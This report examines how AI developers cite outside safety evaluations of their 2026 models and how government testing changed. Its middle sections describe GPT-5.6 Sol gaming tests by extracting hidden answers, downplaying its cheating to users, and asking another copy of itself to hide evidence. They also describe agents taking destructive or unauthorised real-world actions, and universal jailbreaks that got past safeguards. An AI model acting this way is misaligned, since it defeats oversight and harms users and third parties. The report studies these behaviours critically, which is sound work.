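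In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic cited this result in a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its partners' success in finding bugs "tallies with external testers' experience," and that according to UK AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges "end to end." This was accurate, but Anthropic left out the number of failed attempts and the fact that the ranges had no defenders. It also cited two academic benchmarks and disclosed further down that it had supported their development.

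METR had tested an early snapshot during a limited window in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to the news aggregator traeai. The Decoder reported that METR could not be more precise because only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

Anthropic's Alex Albert promoted METR's work in a post quoted by gentic.news, writing that the model's time horizon was "more than 2x the next best model" at an 80% success rate. This was a reasonable figure to choose because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, and METR has more tasks of that shorter length. METR (2026) had also written in January that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars than the figures for each model. But gentic.news wrongly described the time horizon as how long an agent can work before it needs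 human help. It actually refers to how long the task would take a skilled person. The measure also applies mainly to software tasks, and METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen.

### Is this different from citing a test for safety?

Short tests are less of a problem when the model succeeds, as with the jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI knew that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network because the model had done so, and more time or better tools would probably have raised its score. The limits that weakened METR's results for o1-preview therefore weaken Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview much less.

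The main weakness of a claim about ability is that the test may be easier than the real world. A model that takes over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts might never succeed against a bank with a security team. UK AISI included this caveat in its post, and Anthropic should have included a short version when it cited the ranges.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to advertise the result, since customers pay for more capable models. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI's test was useful because it gave readers evidence from a body that had no product to sell.

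Readers could still take such a mention to mean that a government which had examined a dangerous model was satisfied with the plans for it. In its post, UK AISI did not assess Anthropic's plan for limiting access. It had separately tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage research, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, saw "a troubling pattern" in those findings. Anthropic did not mention the findings in its May update, which is understandable because that post was about software security. But "tested by UK AISI" could refer to either piece of work, and the two support different conclusions about whether to trust the model.

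### METR's quick test of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, on June 9. METR (2026) published a summary of its "preliminary evaluation" the same day, whereas readers had waited four weeks for the tester's account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR wanted a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, so it used only 38 of its hardest software tasks. If a model fails nearly all of them, a tester can conclude that its abilities lie below that level without running the easier tasks. Mythos 5 did too well for this to work. It generally beat an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find an upper bound by testing alone.

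The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR thought the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading-edge projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on its tests, background information about trends and earlier models, and "a small amount" of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

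Anthropic made two claims before writing that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion." METR's summary supports them to different degrees:

- **The model's abilities were on the expected trendline.** METR found its results consistent with a model that was "roughly on-trend," so the two texts match closely. But METR had used information from Anthropic to confirm this, so its agreement was not fully independent.
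- **The model remained well below Anthropic's human engineers.** METR did not compare it with them. A model could fail to run a project reliably for several weeks and still match an engineer on most of the tasks within it.

"Consistent" was therefore a fair word, and METR had used it too. But Anthropic's sentence left out that METR had looked for an upper limit and failed to find one. That is the most important fact in METR's summary for judging a claim that a model remains well below some level.

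### What OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 and released them to the public on July 9. METR published its evaluation of the strongest one, Sol, on the day the preview began. OpenAI had given it:

- the final checkpoint
- a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards
- the raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
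- updated answers to key questions from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, which play a similar part to the assurance checklist for GPT-5

This was much better access than METR had to GPT-4, whose final version it never saw. The guide also addressed a problem from o1, when METR had to work out for itself how the model preferred to use tools. Access without safeguards also has risks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that agents in a UK AISI test that summer took unauthorised actions on the real internet.

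METR still could not get a reliable time horizon because Sol cheated too often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same simple agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### How one set of results gave three time horizons

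METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The figures are so far apart because METR does not observe a time horizon directly. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. One can write such a curve as

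p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is exactly one half when t equals h.

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It then makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. The curve through these two points gives:

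- about 7 hours if cheating counts as failure, because the model succeeded in 3 of 10 long attempts
- 16 hours if the tester leaves the cheating out, because it succeeded in 3 of 6
- about 91 hours if cheating counts as success, because it succeeded in 7 of 10

These numbers are invented, but they show why the highest figure rises so sharply. If the model seems to do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, the curve is nearly flat and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the test, where the tester has no data and must extrapolate. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to both of Sol's higher figures. The lowest figure is below 16 hours, but its interval extends well above that.

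Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for these tasks, so the interval became extremely wide.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, though finding a hidden answer also takes some skill. METR did not consider any of the figures "a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities. The treatment of cheating changed Sol's result about 24-fold. By comparison, when METR (2026) examined its statistical assumptions in March, it found that capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50% time horizon by only 10% to 15%.

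How often a model cheats also depends on the test. METR thought its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks could affect the rate. UK AISI's results support this. In its hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5 at 15%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A company could therefore have given opposite impressions of whether the new model cheated more, depending on which tester it quoted, even if it quoted accurately.

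### Why METR was still fairly reassured

METR did not think Sol was significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It therefore believed that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

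METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed this and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training the model against its chain of thought. Such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

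This argument is reasonable but limited. Catching many clumsy attempts at misbehaviour suggests that the monitoring probably works, but it does not show how many skilled attempts go undetected. METR acknowledged this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already showed signs of this, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR added that a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

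The other testers' results, as OpenAI summarised them in the system card, also show how much this reassurance depends on access to the model's reasoning. UK AISI found Sol easier to monitor than before when it could read that reasoning, and harder when it could see only actions and messages. On machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets, Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was cheating, then played this down to the user.

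Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but OpenAI cautioned that Sol might just be showing its awareness less. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with. This is a stronger conclusion than Apollo was willing to draw about Claude Opus 4.6, but it only compares Sol with those earlier models and doesn't establish that the risk is low.

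UK AISI also found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. When it placed Sol partway through an act of sabotage, Sol continued in about 1% of cases, and in 76% of those it did not tell the user. UK AISI advised caution because its tests covered a limited set of scenarios and Sol sometimes recognised them as tests.

### OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions

METR disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI had to approve the text, on much the same terms as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But according to a footnote, OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

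METR's judgements about risk drew on OpenAI's benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents, so OpenAI could probably have blocked the publication of at least some of those judgements. A company has little reason to block a conclusion that its monitoring works well. But if the same incidents had alarmed METR, OpenAI could have used the same right to keep METR's concerns from the public.

METR wrote that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide. More than two years earlier, it had denied auditing GPT-4. Its access had improved greatly since then, but it still had no guaranteed right to warn anyone.

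METR still called the evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supported trying out new kinds of testing before adding the friction of a formal oversight arrangement. This is a sensible way to develop better tests, as long as nobody treats the trial as the finished system.

### OpenAI's summary beside METR's report

OpenAI summarised METR's work in six sentences of the system card, labelled them as its own summary and linked to the full report. The table compares each sentence with METR's text.

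| OpenAI's summary | METR's report |
|---|---|
| METR evaluated Sol on its time horizon tasks | METR "initiated" this evaluation |
| The result "depends heavily" on how METR detects and treats cheating | METR agrees, and gives the three figures |
| METR found an "unusually high" rate of cheating and did not consider the result robust | The rate was the highest of any public model tested with the same agent software |
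| OpenAI believes the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence | METR does not offer this explanation |
| This "broadly aligns" with OpenAI's own experiments | METR discusses incidents OpenAI shared, but does not attribute them to persistence |
| METR considered other results and incident reports and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research | METR did "not believe" it would, because of benchmark scores and the long-term trend |

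OpenAI correctly conveyed the main point, that the time horizon was not reliable. Leaving out the three figures was defensible, since METR trusted none of them and a headline writer might have singled out 270 hours. But the figures would have shown readers how large the uncertainty was.

OpenAI's explanation for the cheating is less convincing. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so better instruction following is an odd reason for more of it. Persistence is more plausible, since OpenAI had found in its own simulations that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, Sol ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named. OpenAI marked the explanation as its own belief, but placed it within a summary of someone else's report.

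In the last sentence, OpenAI also described METR's reasoning imprecisely. METR used the incident reports mainly to judge whether OpenAI could detect misalignment, not whether Sol could automate research. OpenAI left out its right to block conclusions and METR's warning about formal oversight. It also left out METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring, so it was not simply selecting the flattering parts.

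### What the two announcements said

OpenAI named no outside tester in either launch announcement. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that it had worked with "third-party testers" on extensive red-teaming by human experts. In July, it described its "most intensive safety evaluations to date," including "robust capability and safeguard testing with external experts." Two weeks earlier, METR had said that it did not have a "robust" measurement of Sol's capabilities. OpenAI's phrase covered several testers, some of whom got clear results, but a reader would not guess that one of the best-known capability tests had failed to produce a reliable measurement.

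OpenAI did not name the experts, so it did not rely on METR's or UK AISI's reputation. This also made the claim harder to check, because readers had to open the system card to identify them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also used UK AISI's hacking tests very differently. Anthropic publicly cited its result as evidence of the model's power, while OpenAI reported its own only in the card. Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, from start to finish in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, but that difference means little with so few attempts. In June, OpenAI said publicly that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks." That sentence looks too reassuring, given that Sol completed the simulated attack most of the time. In July, OpenAI added the words "against hardened targets,"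 which fits the evidence much better, because UK AISI had concluded only that Sol could attack small company networks with weak security.

The private testers' reports were also more mixed than the announcements suggested. The security company Irregular found Sol only equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, though the model discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. SecureBio thought the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience. OpenAI included both findings in the card and disclosed that, in its own tests, the model handled dangerous biology requests slightly less safely than GPT-5.5.

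The largest gap between the announcements and the card concerned jailbreaks. In both announcements, OpenAI said it had used about 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the card, the best attack from this search at first succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as developing an exploit, and they did not seem to make the model less capable.

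UK AISI had unusually good access, including to the reasoning of the system that checks Sol's answers, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer to find jailbreaks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch and warned in July that people would find new ones. UK AISI also expected more testing to turn up similar attacks. Customers would have learned more about the safeguards from UK AISI's forecast than from the number of computing hours.

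The US government had more influence over the launch than any of these testers. OpenAI had limited the June preview at the government's request. Štandard's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 After US Security Review* (2026) cites Axios as reporting that the Commerce Department then approved a wider release after additional government testing. OpenAI's July card has sections on METR, UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, but none on the US government's tests.

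## May to October 2026: What a government test told the public

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, CAISI was reportedly under instructions to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The US government was arranging to see more models before release, while the public learned less about what it found. UK AISI kept publishing, but in September it lost early access to at least one American model.

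### CAISI's agreements with five companies

When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," referring to censorship and regulation in the name of national security. He wanted CAISI to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure, as quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). CAISI was therefore supposed to help the industry as well as test its products.

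On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI's own announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes fairly deep access:

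- CAISI can test models before release and assess them again afterwards.
- Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- It can run tests in classified settings.
- Experts from other parts of the government can take part. They meet in a taskforce that includes the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence.

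CAISI wrote that it studies abilities and risks related to national security, and the state of international competition in AI. It did not mention deception or loss of human control, which UK AISI, METR and Apollo all examine. A model could show nothing unusual in CAISI's tests and still mislead its users.

An agreement also does not show that CAISI has tested a particular model. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, but it did not name the models. A customer therefore cannot look up whether CAISI tested a given product, which version it had, or how long it had access. CAISI had announced agreements with three companies, but Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, said it had announced early access to three of the country's most powerful models.

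### What CAISI had to stop publishing

A few days later, the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign. Trump signed the order on June 2.

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of these officials was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

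Gold described wider restrictions. In that account, the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public, and even meetings with other agencies were forbidden. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the meetings, and both rely on anonymous sources, so the exact terms are uncertain. In both, CAISI had to stop publishing its findings.

It did not stop completely. On July 23, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot planned to make it open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes found that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking:

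| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 still finished the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes called the results preliminary and said they had run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

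The report would have been more helpful to customers judging GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5 if the institutes had named the American models in their written findings instead of referring to them only as a group. Anyone who had followed the launches could make a good guess, because the top success rates for The Last Ones, 6 and 7 out of 10, match the earlier results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The available reporting does not show whether the pause applied only to American companies' models or whether officials approved a single exception. In November, the Associated Press said CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

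Publishing results only for foreign models would give readers a skewed picture, because they would learn that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed but not what CAISI had found about American safeguards. UK AISI had found ways past GPT-5.6's protections in every round of its testing, so American models had weaknesses too, though these probably took more work to exploit. In a June 30 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models but also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research in general "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

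The Associated Press story also raised doubts about CAISI's independence. By then the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In April the White House had removed CAISI's leader, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Readers may trust a government test because they assume that technical staff decide what it shows. These events made that assumption less safe, although they don't make CAISI dependent on the companies it tests.

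### What an unpublished test can tell readers

A company that writes only that the US government tested its model tells readers that a test took place, which is the weakest of the four claims a mention can convey. Anthropic's 2024 launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also said no more than that, but the institutes published a joint report four weeks later. While CAISI's reports were on hold, readers could not expect a similar report.

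The mention still has some value. A tester can help a company fix a problem without telling the public, and CAISI listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of its agreements. The government can also act on what it learns. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that effectively took them off the market, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again. According to Gold, Anthropic considered the government's response overblown. Either way, companies now had reason to think that an alarming result could stop a launch.

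If a company releases a model after the government tests it, perhaps officials saw nothing they thought worth stopping. How reassuring that is depends on how readily they intervene. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous hacking ability, and the test finds it every time. If officials would hold back 8 of those 10, then 92 models are released and 2 of them are dangerous, or about 2%. If officials would hold back just 1, then 99 are released and 9 are dangerous, or about 9%, which is hardly better than the 10% with no test. Readers would see the same sentence in the announcement either way, so they cannot tell which case is closer to the truth unless the government publishes its results or at least its criteria.

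### The security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report could guide attackers, and developers could train their models on any test questions it revealed.

Some tests have to be secret. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign adversaries might steal or tamper with American technology. Companies may also share more with officials who can keep the information confidential.

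These are strong arguments for withholding methods and dangerous details, but much weaker ones for withholding everything. The government could state which version it tested, for how long and in what areas, and whether it found a serious problem that remained at launch, without teaching anyone how to attack a computer. The Kimi K3 assessment gives scores and explains their limits without including instructions for an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing their own models' hacking results, so the additional risk from a short government summary looks small, though an official might object that even a general warning about an American model would tell attackers which one to use.

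### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The June order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary process for seeing models before release, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. CAISI was not among them. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report.

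The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but did not publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The public's knowledge of the framework comes from the order and from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

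| Question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| What does the government test? | Advanced hacking ability, using classified tests |
| Which models are covered? | Reportedly closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks. The threshold is classified |
| Which version does it test? | Reportedly one as close to launch-ready as possible |
| How long does it have? | Up to 30 days before release |
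| Who sees the results? | The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers |
| Can it block a launch? | The order says the framework is not a licensing or "preclearance" requirement |
| May a company advertise taking part? | Unknown |

In principle, this would fix two problems with earlier tests. The government would see something close to the released product, unlike METR with GPT-4 or UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.5. Thirty days would also give testers 20 to 22 weekdays, enough to meet the 20-business-day standard in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could comply by offering a week. The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also interprets the 30 days as coming before a company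 shares the model with other "trusted partners," so the public launch might be even later.

In another improvement Nolan describes, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. METR had complained in 2025 that testing just before launch comes too late to prevent harm from a developer's internal use. This rule would limit such use for up to a month, but not in the months before the review.

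The framework has two large gaps. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. And because the classified tests measure hacking, a company that passed them would learn little about whether its model deceives people or helps with biological weapons.

### Could a company advertise that it took part?

The framework was expected to include confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but nobody outside the process can say whether these cover a company's launch announcement. On July 21, just before the framework was finished, Google said that the government had received access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the launch, according to Forlini. In that statement, Google did not claim that officials had tested the model thoroughly or were satisfied with it.

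If the rules allow it, a company could truthfully say the same about the new framework. Calling a model "government-approved" would be misleading, because the order rejects preclearance. Smaller developers still worry that customers will see reviewed models as approved. Nolan reports that they fear the framework will favour closed models that appear to have government approval, while makers of open-weight models are unsure whether they can submit theirs. A published framework could have addressed this with one sentence specifying what companies may say about a review.

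Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness could prevent. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

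### UK AISI's incident

At the start of the summer, UK AISI seemed to be in a much stronger position than CAISI. According to Gold, it had a much larger budget and about three times as many staff as CAISI, which had roughly 30. On July 8, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI was getting access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

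Later that month, one of the institute's tests went wrong. AI agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 test runs. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17, and those running on Sol took two. The institute found no resulting harm.

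The agents had internet access, and the institute had turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The rate of about 8% of runs therefore does not apply to ordinary customers' use. The counts also do not mean that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times worse than Sol, because Nolan reports that the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

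The incident complicates the case for giving outside testers deeper access, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous if the tester's security fails. But keeping the work inside a company would not have avoided the risk, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

UK AISI disclosed the incident itself and paused such testing. It had partly resumed the testing by October 1, when it published an update on its security changes and remaining work. On October 23 it followed with an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Both models had launched before the incident, so neither company could have included it in its launch material.

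### The White House asks companies to wait

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

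That is a reasonable concern if a model can find serious flaws in American networks. The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model," which is harder to reconcile with earlier events. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its July release. American officials were reviewing the model around the same time, but there is no public record of which government went first.

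The order matters because, if an American review takes the full 30 days, the British institute will have no time to test the model before release unless the two reviews overlap or the company delays its launch.

The restriction may not have lasted long. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but had no immediate response from the White House or either company.

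### Which launches went ahead without a British test?

The clearest case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give to UK AISI before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this publicly. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access, including to international partners. A careful reader could infer that UK AISI probably did not have the model, but the implication is easy to miss because the passage is about who could use Mythos 5.1, not who tested it.

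It is less clear whether three models released on September 22 had a British test: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked these launches to the White House request and said Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by publication. The news reports establish the request, but they do not prove that all three models went without a British test.

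Before 2026, a missing test could be a mild warning sign, though never a strong one. Testing was voluntary, so a company that avoided it might have expected a bad result, but UK AISI also could not test every model and might skip a modest upgrade. By September, a missing British test was even weaker evidence. The institute might have paused the relevant work, or the White House might have asked the company to wait, and neither reason indicates how safe the model is.

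Companies could prevent this confusion by stating in the system card which of their usual testers did not take part, and why. A company might hesitate to publicise a private government request, or worry that customers would see a tester's absence as a sign of danger. But if it mentions UK AISI only when the institute takes part, readers who remember earlier launches may assume the institute is still testing its models.

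If the institute loses early access, it can still test a model once it is public. On September 28 it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier. In simulations, Astra took unauthorised actions like those in the July incident more often than previous OpenAI models. Customers could use that finding to decide how much freedom to give the model, but many had already been using it for weeks.

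## September to November 2026: The latest launches beside the testers' texts

In autumn 2026, METR tested models for three Anthropic launches: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Each time, Anthropic printed METR's summary in the system card and METR posted it on its site. The Opus 5.5 launch allows the closest comparison between a company's sentence and a tester's text, because METR stated what its work was not meant to check.

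### What Anthropic wrote about Opus 5.5

In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the company's pace of development for a sustained period. The next sentence reads, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

Anthropic used almost the same sentence for Mythos 5 in June and another version of it for Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Both named METR. The Opus 5.5 summary omits the name, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether one group or several did the testing.

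Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. In the next sentence, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was its strongest model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which it called its most comprehensive alignment test.

Launch posts also use "tester" more loosely. Further down the announcement, Anthropic said one tester had finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day and another had asked several Claude models to each build a game. These people were trying out the product, probably as early customers, and their praise was not about safety.

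### What METR examined in 10 business days

METR (2026) tried to assess two claims:

- Using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.
- AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing Opus 5.5.

Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days through its API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. METR ran five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), uses a set of arguments rated by people to test reasoning about concepts.

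Ten business days is half of what the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, but more than three times what UK AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A full 20 business days would have been awkward given Anthropic's release schedule. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so METR would have had to start on it before Mythos 5.1 was public.

METR then said that the evidence it had collected about the model's research abilities "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. It also said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

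### Is Anthropic's sentence true?

METR's findings were very probably consistent with Anthropic's determination in the literal sense that they did not contradict it. METR's views on closely related models fit that determination well. METR judged that Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic rated as equal to or slightly behind Opus 5.5 at AI research, was probably unable to automate whole projects lasting several weeks. On September 23, the day after the Opus 5.5 launch, METR also thought that an early version of Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

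The sentence appears in a paragraph about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, directly after a finding that bears on one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic called that finding a "determination." Most readers would conclude that outsiders had checked whether the model stayed below the threshold, but METR had written that this was not the purpose of its work.

METR's questions differ from Anthropic's measure, and the difference could matter in practice. Suppose METR would call research "dramatically accelerated" only if AI had made it three times as fast, and AI had actually made it 2.5 times as fast. METR could then correctly report no dramatic acceleration even though Anthropic had passed its own twofold threshold. Neither of METR's two questions is about whether the model could replace Anthropic's staff, although evidence about difficult tasks is somewhat relevant to that.

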